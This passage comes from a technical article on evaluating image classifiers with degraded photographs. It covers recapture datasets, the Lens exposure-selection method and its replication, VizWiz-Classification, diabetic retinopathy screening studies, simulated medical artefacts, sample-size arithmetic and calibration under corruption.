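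Short training can't be the whole explanation, because it was long enough to add almost 6 points on ImageNet-C. Perhaps a network can quickly adapt to particular distortions but needs many more images to learn features that still work in badly exposed images, though neither experiment tests this.

The training data may differ too. Baek and colleagues list the released network as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues list the network pretrained on ImageNet-21K separately from the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, so the first description may be a mistake. If it is correct, some of the 11-point advantage could come from the additional pictures.

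A better test would be to train two ResNet-50s from scratch on the same pictures, one with the augmentations and one without. For now, the released network is better evidence about the augmentations as developers normally use them, and the fine-tuning experiment is evidence about adding them briefly to an already trained network.

### Automatic exposure and the best settings

Baek and colleagues also compared automatic exposure with the manual settings. In the table, each model's "best setting" is the one that gave it the highest accuracy on the test pictures.

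| Model | Original files (%) | Automatic exposure (%) | Average of 27 settings (%) | Best setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.6 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 83.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
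| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

EfficientNet-B0, which has 5 million parameters, performed better with its best camera setting than OpenCLIP-h, which has 632 million, performed with automatic exposure. Baek and colleagues conclude that researchers may have focused too much on improving models and too little on taking pictures that suit them. They add that the best pictures for a network were sometimes so bright that people found them hard to interpret.

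The figures for automatic exposure are suspiciously low, however. The ordinary ResNet-50 did worse with automatic exposure than it did on average across 27 settings, several of which make the picture almost unrecognizable. Yet the network is right on 86% of the original files, and many ImageNet photographs probably come from cameras that set the exposure automatically. The recapture setup may be partly responsible, because the camera measured the light across the entire frame, including whatever surrounded the picture, and may have chosen the wrong exposure for the picture.

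Results at the best settings show roughly how much recapture reduces accuracy when the exposure is good. The ordinary ResNet-50 loses about 6 points between the original files and its best setting, while DINOv2-g loses half a point. This loss includes the effects of the screen, the lens, the camera's processing and the cropping, which can't be separated using these data.

### Lens and ImageNet-ES-Diverse

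If the best setting differs from picture to picture and from model to model, a camera could try several and let the model choose. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, propose a method of this kind, called Lens. The camera photographs the scene $s$ at every setting $p$ in a list $P$. The classifier processes every shot $x_{s,p}$ and converts its label scores into probabilities. Its confidence in a shot is the highest of these probabilities, and Lens picks the shot with the highest confidence:

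$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p\in P}\ \max_{c}\ \Pr(c\mid x_{s,p}),$$

where $c$ runs over the possible labels. The method needs no correct labels and no additional training.

A television gives off its own light, so the lamps had little effect on the pictures in ImageNet-ES. To test Lens under a wider range of conditions, Baek and colleagues made a second collection, ImageNet-ES-Diverse. They printed the 1,000 test pictures at 600 dots per inch, each in the centre of its own A4 sheet of PVC. They used six magnets to fix each sheet to a board 28 centimetres from the camera, and photographed it under six combinations of brightness from two lamps. They took five automatic shots and 27 manual ones of each print per combination, for a total of 192,000 photographs. They cropped all the photographs of a print with the same coordinates, which were marked once by hand.

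The next table gives the average accuracy of 12 classifiers on both collections. The "best fixed setting" is the one with the highest average accuracy over all classifiers and both collections. For the "best setting for each picture", a picture counts as correct if the classifier gets at least one of its 27 shots right.

| How the camera settings are chosen | ImageNet-ES (%) | ImageNet-ES-Diverse (%) |
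|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Random manual setting | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| Best fixed setting | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Lens | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Best setting for each picture | 95.4 | 77.3 |

Lens beat automatic exposure by about 26 points on both collections, but on the prints it was only 1.5 points better than the best fixed setting. The last row of the table is an upper limit that no real method could reach, because it counts an image as correct if any of the classifier's 27 attempts is correct. It can therefore exceed the classifiers' 90.7% average on the original files.

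Photographing each scene 27 times took 2.41 seconds. Baek and colleagues cut this to 0.16 seconds by using only the 18 fastest settings. A ResNet-18's accuracy barely changed on the screen pictures (from 73.8% to 73.7%) but fell from 34.6% to 25.1% on the prints. Prints give off no light, so short exposures often leave them too dark.

Lens also relies on a classifier being more confident when it is right, but a classifier can be confidently wrong. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined the shots that Lens chose on ImageNet-ES-Diverse and found that many of the wrong predictions came from shots for which the network's internal responses were far from its usual responses to ImageNet pictures. Their method picks the five shots with the most typical responses, makes cropped and mirrored versions of each, and takes a vote among the most certain predictions. With a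 version of CLIP, it reached 67.3% accuracy on the prints, compared with 64.7% for Lens. Voting over all 27 shots already reached 66.4%, so most of the improvement came from combining predictions rather than choosing better shots.

Im and colleagues tested only on the two existing collections. If automatic exposure did badly there because of how the pictures were displayed or printed, their comparison with automatic exposure has the same problem.

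### The same pictures in four new setups

Yuan and colleagues tested this possibility. They randomly chose 20 of the 1,000 source pictures in ImageNet-ES-Diverse, printed them again and photographed them with a Sony camera under one studio lamp at five brightness levels. They used the same 27 manual settings as the original collection and also took three automatic shots at each brightness level.

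They varied the print size and the lens zoom. The small prints use one printed dot per pixel at 600 dots per inch, so a picture 500 pixels wide is about 2 centimetres wide on paper. The large prints are 13 centimetres wide. The table compares the average accuracy of 12 classifiers in these setups with their accuracy on the released photographs of the same 20 pictures. It also gives the width of the final crop for a typical 500-pixel picture.

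| Setup | Crop width (pixels) | Automatic exposure (%) | Lens (%) | Best fixed setting (%) | Best setting for each picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released photographs | 278 | 28.4 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 74.6 |
| Small print | 310 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 79.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 840 | 60.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 81.3 |
| Large print | 1,925 | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 5,185 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 95.8 |

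On the released photographs, Lens beat automatic exposure by 20.6 points. In all four new setups, automatic exposure was ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 points. These differences are too small to be evidence that automatic exposure is better, since one picture out of 20 counts for 5 points, but they do give good evidence that the large advantage of Lens depended on something in the original setup. The results also vary by model. For example, the ordinary ResNet-50 did better with Lens in three of the four setups.

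The setup also affected the comparison between classifiers. The following accuracies, from the per-model results of Yuan and colleagues, are for automatic exposure.

| Setup | ResNet-50 (%) | ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix (%) | ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released photographs | 11.7 | 26.0 | 9.0 |
| Small print | 20.0 | 64.3 | 33.7 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 30.0 | 61.0 | 49.0 |
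| Large print | 70.0 | 71.0 | 86.3 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 71.3 | 71.7 | 84.7 |

On the small prints, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was 31 to 44 points ahead of the ordinary ResNet-50. On the large prints, its lead almost disappeared and ResNet-152 overtook it. The size of the prints therefore determined whether augmentation or network size appeared to matter more. The released network's advantage on ImageNet-ES may likewise depend on how large the pictures appeared on the screen and how much detail the camera recorded.

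### Why the results changed

Yuan and colleagues suggest four possible causes: the quality of the print and its capture, how the camera measured the light, the lighting, and the camera and lens. They did not test these separately.

In their own experiment, accuracy with the best fixed setting rose from 55.2% on the small prints to 86.7% on the large ones. Automatic exposure doesn't affect that figure, so the improvement must come mostly from the additional detail. A small print loses detail in printing and again when only a small part of the sensor records it. In the released photographs, a picture that was originally 500 pixels wide is only 278 pixels wide. Yuan and colleagues also found that these photographs looked blurrier and had less texture than their own.

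Lost detail is a less convincing explanation for why automatic exposure failed in the original collection. The small-print setup was meant to resemble the original one, and with well-chosen manual settings the original and small-print setups gave similar results (51.5% and 55.2% respectively for the best fixed setting, 49.0% and 52.3% for Lens). Only automatic exposure gave very different results, at 28.4% in the original setup and 53.9% in the small-print one, which suggests that the two cameras set very different exposures.

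Metering, the camera's measurement of light, could produce such a difference. A white page around a small picture can make the camera underexpose the picture, and cropping then hides the cause. Many of the released photographs taken with automatic settings do look dark. But Yuan and colleagues also placed small prints on white pages, and their camera also measured light across the frame, so metering could explain the difference only if the two cameras metered differently. Checking this requires the uncropped originals and their exposure data.

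The lighting also differed, with two lamps in the original setup and a single lamp with a large diffuser in the new one, and nobody matched the amount of light. Yuan and colleagues found no clear sign that the original lighting was unusually difficult. The new experiment also changed the camera and lens along with everything else, and cameras differ in how they choose the ISO value, adjust tones and compress files.

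Twenty pictures are enough to detect a difference this large but not to estimate it precisely. A single classifier with an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points on 20 independent pictures. Photographing each picture under five lights and 27 settings adds little precision, because a picture that is hard under one light is often hard under the others. Yuan and colleagues also did not repeat the screen version, so it is unknown whether the 26-point advantage of Lens on ImageNet-ES would hold in a different setup.

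### Photographing real objects

Printed pictures lack depth, real shadows and shiny surfaces, so Yuan and colleagues added the small trial with four replica objects under three kinds of light, this time letting Lens choose from 288 manual settings. Average accuracy across the 12 classifiers was 62.5% with automatic exposure, 54.9% with the best fixed setting and 51.4% with Lens. Automatic exposure won for eight classifiers and Lens for two, with a tie for the other two.

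The longer list of settings may have made Lens less accurate, because each additional shot is another chance for a confident mistake, and one such mistake is enough to decide the prediction. Yet in 97.9% of cases, at least one of the 288 shots led to the right answer, so better ways of choosing the settings could still help a great deal, even if some of those answers were right by chance.

The trial is too small to rank the methods, since a single case changes a classifier's accuracy by 8.3 points. The objects were scale models, and the task was easier than usual because any of 118 dog breeds counted as a correct label for the dog. The trial does show that the result on the released prints does not hold for cameras in general.

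### Controls for a recapture test

A team that wants to use recapture can guard against these problems with some additional photographs and careful records.

**The team should first photograph every picture in good conditions.** This undegraded recapture uses even light, low ISO, sharp focus and an exposure set for the picture itself. Suppose a classifier is right on 86% of the original files, 80% of the undegraded recaptures and 55% of the dark ones. Comparing the dark photographs with the files would attribute a 31-point loss to darkness, but 6 of those points are lost even in good light. The two effects may not add up exactly, since darkness can do more harm to a print with little detail than to a sharp one. If the loss in good light is large, the team should improve the print or the camera position before going on.

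The test image should fill enough of the frame that its crop has at least as many pixels as the source file and more than the classifier's input. Pixel count alone doesn't guarantee detail, so it helps to photograph a pattern of fine lines at the same size and check that the lines remain separate. If the test images are displayed on a screen, the team should also check for moiré, the wavy stripes that appear when the screen's pixel grid interferes with the sensor's.

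In a test of automatic exposure, the area around the test image should be about as bright as the surroundings where the system will be used. Otherwise, a white page or a black room can determine the exposure. The team should save the settings the camera chose for each automatic shot and look at a few uncropped photographs.

Researchers should test with more than one setup. Two print sizes and two cameras give four setups, and changing only the print size or only the camera shows how each affects the results. If a method wins in only one setup, researchers should state that instead of reporting only an average. A team that trains on recaptures should reserve at least one camera and one room for the final test.

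A test should use many pictures and fewer camera settings. With 200 independent pictures, the standard error at 50% accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 11 points for 20. A team could photograph 200 pictures at six realistic settings under two lights in 2,400 shots. It should report accuracy for each setting so that a few black or white frames don't dominate the average.

**Record everything that affects the picture.** Yuan and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of the original printing procedure because its full description is not public. Even the two descriptions of the ImageNet-ES validation set disagree about one aperture, which is f/9 in the paper and f/8 in its supplement. A complete record includes:

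- the source files, the files sent to the printer or screen, and the physical size of the picture;
- the printer and paper, or the screen and its brightness;
- the type and position of the lamps, and the amount of light measured at the picture;
- the camera, lens, distance, focal length, and the focus, metering and white balance modes;
- the ISO value, shutter speed and aperture of every shot, including the automatic ones;
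- the uncropped photographs and the crop coordinates.

The test should include some real objects as well as prints. The most informative design compares each object with its own picture. The team photographs, say, 30 objects in good light and prints the photographs. It then photographs each object and its print under the same poor light, with the same camera and at about the same size in the frame. Some objects should be shiny or deep, and some should move if motion blur matters, because flat prints on a board are least realistic in these respects. If the classifier does much better on the prints than on the objects, the team can't rely on prints for that kind of degradation and needs to photograph real objects.

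## Collecting degraded images from the place of use

Laboratory photographs show only the conditions the tester thought of. A camera at a loading dock may also photograph parcels through a film of soot, or when they are half out of the frame. Pictures from the place of use include these unexpected conditions, and a random sample of the pictures shows how common each condition is. Web collections such as Real Blurry Images can't show this, because people choose which pictures to upload.

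### VizWiz-Classification

Blind people often photograph an object to ask a sighted person or an app what it is. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) introduced the first public collection of these pictures and questions, and notes that the photographers can't check what their pictures show. Such collections therefore contain blur, bad light and fingers over the lens that a sighted person would probably have noticed and corrected.

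Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, turned 39,189 of these pictures into a test for ImageNet classifiers. Each picture already had five captions, which Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, had published, and most had labels for quality flaws. The new test, VizWiz-Classification, took four steps:

1. A program searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. Bafghi and Gurari dropped rare classes, ambiguous names such as "boxer" and classes that need expert knowledge, such as dog breeds. They added some rare but clear ones and ended up with 218.
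2. They kept the 15,567 pictures for which at least two of the five captions named one of these classes.
3. Crowdworkers ticked every object they saw in a list of ten suggestions. Of 100 applicants, 38 passed an entrance test and 31 also passed a trial round. After the trial, three people labelled each picture, and a label needed two votes.
4. Classes with fewer than four pictures dropped out, which left 8,900 pictures in 200 classes.

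About 36% of the pictures have more than one label, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of them. This is fairer than ImageNet's single label when a lamp and a lampshade are both in view.

The second step removes many of the worst pictures, such as those so dark that the caption writers couldn't name the object. VizWiz-Classification therefore can't measure how often users take pictures that nobody could interpret. A team collecting its own test set can keep such pictures if it learns the correct label in another way, for example from a barcode scan or a second photograph.

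The next table gives the number of pictures with each flaw, the typical drop in accuracy from clean pictures across 100 models, and the accuracy of VOLO, the best of those models.

| Flaw | Pictures | Typical loss (points) | VOLO's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,949 | – | 59.7 |
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 | 55.4 |
| Blur | 2,528 | 6.0 | 56.9 |
| Poor framing | 3,755 | 7.5 | 54.7 |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 | 53.1 |
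| Rotated | 1,112 | 14.6 | 49.6 |
| Obstructed | 169 | 17.5 | 40.8 |
| Any of the six | 5,193 | 10.3 | 51.8 |

Bafghi and Gurari call all 5,193 flawed pictures "corrupted", but a badly framed or rotated picture can be sharp and well lit. At most 3,304 of the pictures are blurred, dark, overexposed or obstructed, and fewer if some have more than one of these flaws. At least 1,889, more than a third, are therefore included only because of framing or rotation, so the loss of 10.3 points does not measure image degradation alone.

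The clean and flawed groups also overlap. A flag needs votes from only two of five people, so a picture can count as both flawless and blurred. Since only 7,147 pictures have flags, at least 1,995 are in both groups. The overlap probably makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

VOLO's scores also appear inconsistent. Its average over the six flaws, weighted by the number of pictures with each, is about 54%, but its score on all the flawed pictures together is 51.8%. If both figures cover the same pictures, those with several flaws must have been easier than those with one, which seems unlikely. The losses are best read as rough indications, especially for the three flaws with only a few hundred pictures or fewer.

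### Most of the loss also occurs on clean pictures

The models' accuracy was typically 41.9 points lower on flawed VizWiz pictures than on ImageNet, and 31.6 points lower on clean ones. About three quarters of the loss therefore occurs even without a reported flaw. VOLO, for example, fell from 87.0% on ImageNet to 59.7% on clean VizWiz pictures, and by another 7.9 points on flawed ones.

The objects, backgrounds, viewpoints and mix of classes differ from ImageNet's. The ten most common classes appear in 5,005 of the 8,900 pictures. Bafghi and Gurari found that standard models did better on these common objects than on rare ones, but ranked in much the same order on both. The uneven mix therefore changes the models' average scores more than their ranking.

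The 60 models that used methods for improving robustness had an effective robustness of only 0.1 points on VizWiz-Classification, compared with 3.7 points for the ten models trained on more data. Neither group lost noticeably less accuracy than expected between clean and flawed pictures.

Across 90 of the models, each additional point on ImageNet-C came with about 0.56 additional points on the flawed VizWiz pictures, or 0.42 for blur alone. Bafghi and Gurari suspect that robustness methods have become too closely fitted to ImageNet-C. That would fit the weak transfer Taori and colleagues found, but ImageNet-C and VizWiz also show different objects, and this difference alone could lower the figures. The newest models in the comparison date from about 2022, so the results provide little evidence about current ones.

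### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. Screening programmes look for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs of the retina. Google developed a classifier for this task. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics to study its use (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

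The developers had trained the classifier on high-quality pictures and programmed it to reject bad ones. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that the classifier identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the classifier rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Patients with rejected pictures had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, and nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures.

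Accuracy on accepted pictures leaves out the pictures a system rejects. If a system rejects 20% of pictures and is right on 90% of the rest, only 72% of all pictures get a correct result. A field test should report both the accuracy on accepted pictures and the share of all pictures that get a correct result.

In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede writes that lighting varied between clinics and that clinicians differ on which images are usable. During the study, the team changed its procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images before sending patients elsewhere.

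Ungradable pictures, meaning those too poor for a diagnosis, were also common elsewhere in the Thai programme. In *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022) examined 19,408 pictures from 2015 and 2017, of which specialists judged 20.9% ungradable. Their counts give ungradable rates of 6% to 43% for individual cameras. The camera with the highest rate had the lowest resolution, 2 megapixels, but resolution doesn't explain the whole pattern. The 16-megapixel version of one model had 28% ungradable pictures, compared with 15% for the 10-megapixel version.

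The patients also differed between cameras, so we can't tell from these figures which camera is better. Srinivasan and colleagues say the ideal test would be to photograph the same patients with every camera.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a later trial of the system at nine Thai clinics. Among 7,651 patients, the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5% for the specialists who reread the pictures. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients because of disease, ungradable pictures or poor eyesight. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025), a review of 18 studies, reports that the system overestimated the number of ungradable pictures in this trial.

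The share of usable pictures varies widely from place to place, so a clinic can't assume its own rate will match one measured elsewhere. Tran and colleagues cite a study in Taiwan in which a trained technician took every picture in a dark room, yet only 69% of 1,432 pictures were good enough. By contrast, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* describes a programme with one camera model and identical lighting, in which 99.8% of 1,996 pictures were gradable.

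### Studies that leave out the ungradable pictures

Many studies with field data discard ungradable pictures before measuring accuracy. The full title of *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022) mentions "real clinical settings", but the researchers kept only the 7,195 gradable pictures out of 7,454. An earlier test of Google's system, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 pictures, all gradable. Such studies measure how well a classifier reads gradable pictures, and their results apply to a clinic only if someone there removes the ungradable ones.

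Discarding ungradable pictures also changes which patients are in the test. In Srinivasan and colleagues' data, patients with ungradable pictures were older than the others (66 versus 58 years on average) and had worse eyesight. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study in India, found cataracts in 21 of the 50 eyes that human graders could not assess. A cataract clouds the eye's lens, which degrades the photograph, and it is also a reason to see a doctor.

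Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) kept the poor-quality pictures in their study, *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*. Staff at ten Danish general practices photographed patients' eyes, and commercial software checked the pictures for red spots on the retina. About six weeks later, an eye clinic widened the same patients' pupils with drops and photographed their eyes again with a different camera. Two eye doctors made the reference diagnosis from the second set of pictures, so a bad first picture could not distort it.

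Human inspectors judged 18.6% of the pictures from the practices ungradable. The software can report insufficient quality, but it never did. Krogh and colleagues give results for all pictures and for gradable ones only, so subtracting the second from the first gives the results for the ungradable ones.

| Pictures | Diseased eyes found | Healthy eyes recognized | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradable | 12 of 15 | 230 of 259 | 88.3 |
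| Ungradable | 2 of 4 | 56 of 58 | 93.5 |

The software was more accurate on the pictures that people could not assess. This is probably because blur hides red spots, so the software reports a healthy eye, and about 94% of the eyes were healthy. Overall accuracy can therefore rise as pictures get worse. The share of diseased eyes that the software finds is more useful, but the bad pictures included only four diseased eyes, far too few to estimate that share.

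### Simulated artefacts in medical images

Simulation can supply as many degraded pictures of diseased eyes as a tester wants. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) created a benchmark from 12 collections of medical pictures covering nine imaging methods. For each collection, they chose typical faults from the literature, such as air bubbles on microscope slides, speckle noise in ultrasound, and black corners in close-up pictures of skin. The faults have five levels of severity, as in ImageNet-C. The score uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so a classifier can't do well by always choosing the most common diagnosis.

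Averaged over the 12 collections, a vision transformer's balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% on clean pictures to 72.0% on corrupted ones, and a ResNet-50's fell from 75.4% to 56.2%. As in other simulations, only the added faults can have caused these drops, whereas field studies such as the Thai ones can't isolate the effect of image quality.

For retinal photographs, Di Salvo and colleagues simulated compression, pixelation, noise, blur, darkness and low contrast. They did not compare their simulated faults with real ones. Krogh and colleagues list dirty lenses, small pupils and cataracts as causes of bad pictures in earlier primary-care studies, and Tran and colleagues mention stray light at the edges. General blur or darkening only partly imitates these problems. A few hundred pictures from the clinic would show which faults the simulation lacks and how common each one is.

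The benchmark's training experiment also shows the value of knowing the faults in advance. Di Salvo and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which for two classes is the chance that a classifier scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one. Training a ResNet-18 on the simulated faults raised its average AUC on the corrupted pictures by 9.2 points. When they left the tested category of fault out of the training, the gain was 4.0 points, about the same as with RandAugment, a general-purpose augmentation (3.9). Most of the advantage over RandAugment therefore came from training on the tested kind of fault.

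### Separating corruption from other differences

Images collected in a new place can also be labelled by a different standard. Shakya, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *From Development to Deployment of AI-assisted Telehealth and Screening*, trained a classifier for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on a public collection of retinal photographs. It was 92% accurate on other photographs from that collection and 84% accurate on photographs from a portable camera in Nepal. The camera, patients and staff were all different, and the Nepalese team used a lower threshold for suspected glaucoma than the one used for the public collection. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from the change in definition.

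A different mix of objects can lower accuracy sharply even when the corruption has little effect. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of bottles and 50% of keys in good light, and 85% and 45% in the dark. If the well-lit pictures show 80% bottles and 20% keys, its accuracy on them is 82%. If the dark pictures show 20% bottles and 80% keys, its accuracy on them is 53%. Overall accuracy falls by 29 points, although darkness lowers it by only 5 points for each object.

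**Paired pictures** remove most of these differences. The team photographs the same scene twice in quick succession, once as the user found it and once after wiping the lens, switching on a lamp or steadying the camera. The team labels both pictures from the good one. Running the classifier on both then shows how much the poor conditions reduce its accuracy. Krogh and colleagues' patients had two sets of photographs, but the study reports the software's results only for the first, so it doesn't provide this comparison.

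**Matched groups** are the next best choice if nobody can repeat the scene. The team matches each degraded picture with a clean one from the same site that shows the same type of object at a similar size in the frame. In the example above, comparing bottles with bottles and keys with keys would give the correct loss of 5 points. Matching can only correct for differences that somebody recorded. If users photograph worn, unreadable labels mostly in dark storerooms, matching by object type and size would still attribute errors caused by wear to the darkness.

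Human accuracy on the same pictures helps show how much information is left in them. People who have not seen the clean versions choose from the classifier's list of labels, with "cannot tell" as an extra option. If they are right on 95% of the dark pictures and the classifier on 60%, a better classifier could probably label many more of them correctly. If people also reach only 60%, a better lamp may be the safer choice. Human failure doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the best models are more accurate than people on several of the distortions in LAION-C.

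The check needs several people. Shakya and colleagues asked four specialists to diagnose the same 100 photographs of eardrums, taken by health assistants with a digital camera. The specialists found 26, 40, 55 and 62 of the pictures impossible to diagnose, mostly because the image quality was poor or something such as earwax blocked the view. A test set that kept only the pictures one specialist could diagnose might be twice as large as another specialist's, and would probably differ in difficulty. VizWiz-Classification has no human accuracy figures, and its labels come from people who looked at the same flawed pictures.

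### Drawing the sample

A team should begin with a random sample of everything the camera produces at all hours and, if the weather matters, over several seasons. The pictures should come straight from the camera, before any filter rejects or user deletes them. Users need to know about the collection and agree to it, because an accidental picture may show something private.

With each picture, the team should save the camera, lens and exposure settings, as in a recapture test, and also:

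- the camera's software version;
- the time, place, weather and light;
- the person who took the picture;
- the last date on which someone cleaned the lens;
- the number of attempts, and whether the system or the user rejected the picture.

A random sample shows how common each condition is, but it contains few examples of rare ones. If 3% of a dock camera's pictures are foggy, a random sample of 400 has about 12 foggy pictures. If the classifier labels 70% of those correctly, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy in fog is about 26 percentage points. Adding another 150 foggy pictures reduces the margin to 7 points.

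Weighting the results by how often fog occurs at the dock keeps the extra fog pictures from distorting the overall accuracy. If the classifier is right on 70% of the fog pictures and 92% of the others, its accuracy at the dock is 0.97 × 92% + 0.03 × 70% = 91.3%. A plain average over all 550 pictures would give 85.5%, because fog makes up 29% of the test set instead of 3%.

### How many pictures are enough

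For $n$ independent pictures and an accuracy of $p$, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 90% accuracy on 400 pictures, this is $1.96\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/400}=0.029$, or about 3 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures.

Pictures from the same day are rarely independent. If the lens is dirty in the morning, it is probably still dirty in the afternoon, and the classifier may make the same mistake all day. Let $m$ be the number of pictures per day and $\rho$ the correlation between the classifier's results on two pictures from the same day, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that it gets either all or none of a day's pictures right. The pictures are then worth only

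$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The table shows the effect for 400 pictures at 90% accuracy if $\rho$ is 0.2.

| Days | Pictures per day | Worth this many independent pictures | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 2 | 333 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 10 | 143 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 40 | 45 | 8.7 |

Taking two pictures a day for 200 days is therefore much better than taking 40 a day for ten days, although both produce 400 pictures. The real value of $\rho$ differs between systems, and a team can estimate its effect by resampling whole days instead of single pictures. Krogh and colleagues' margins are probably somewhat too narrow, because they treat 336 pictures from 183 patients as independent.

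The same formula applies to cameras, patients and users. If all 400 pictures come from one camera, they can't show how much accuracy varies between cameras. The 3-point margin then applies at most to that camera. A company with 30 cameras needs pictures from many of them before it can state an accuracy for the whole fleet.

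## Testing confidence and refusal on degraded images

A classifier that makes many mistakes on degraded images may still be usable if its confidence in them is low, because someone can then check those images or take new ones. A confident mistake usually goes unnoticed. Two classifiers with the same accuracy in fog can therefore differ greatly in how many of their mistakes someone could catch.

A classifier's confidence is normally the highest of its label probabilities, which the softmax formula calculates from the label scores $z_k$:

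$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Nothing in this formula ensures that a classifier with 90% confidence is right nine times out of ten.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin $B_j$ with the accuracy there:

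$$\text{ECE}=\sum_j \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j)-\text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a classifier labels 100 dark pictures. On 60 of them its average confidence is 95%, but it gets only 51 right (85%). On the other 40 its average confidence is 60%, and it gets 26 right (65%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The classifier is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second, but the ECE doesn't distinguish between the two errors. The difference matters because overconfidence lets mistakes through and underconfidence causes unnecessary checks.

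Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the result also depends on how the tester chooses the bins and is unreliable for small test sets. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If a classifier is right on 70% of foggy pictures and has 70% confidence in every prediction, its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score helps because it also depends on how well the classifier tells the labels apart. It is the average squared difference between each label's probability and its true value, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others.

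### Calibration under corruption

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known early study. It tested ResNet-50 networks on 16 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities. Calibration worsened along with accuracy as the corruptions became more severe. The table shows how the expected calibration error (ECE) varied over the corrupted test sets.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
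|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling divides all label scores by one number before the softmax step, which changes the confidence but never the predicted label. Ovadia and colleagues chose the number using clean pictures. The method worked well on those pictures but helped less as the corruption grew. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked much better under corruption, and five networks gave most of the improvement.

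*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks, including ResNet-50, with ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which date from the early 2020s and had more extensive pretraining. On ImageNet-C, the older networks' ECE rose with severity, as in 2019. The newer networks were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE fell as severity increased.

A falling ECE partly reflects the network's underconfidence on clean pictures offsetting the overconfidence that corruption adds. Suppose a network has 75% average confidence and 86% accuracy on clean pictures, and 55% confidence and 52% accuracy on badly corrupted ones. The gap shrinks from 11 points to 3 while the network gets far more pictures wrong. If a developer fixes the underconfidence by raising confidence 11 points everywhere, the network becomes overconfident by 14 points on the corrupted pictures. Hekler and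 colleagues observed this kind of failure in EVA, where temperature scaling set on clean pictures raised ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5.

When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with classification error, even for the newer ConvNeXt and BEiT. They think the newer networks' earlier robustness came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures. A buyer therefore can't infer a fine-tuned classifier's calibration from published results for the network it started from.

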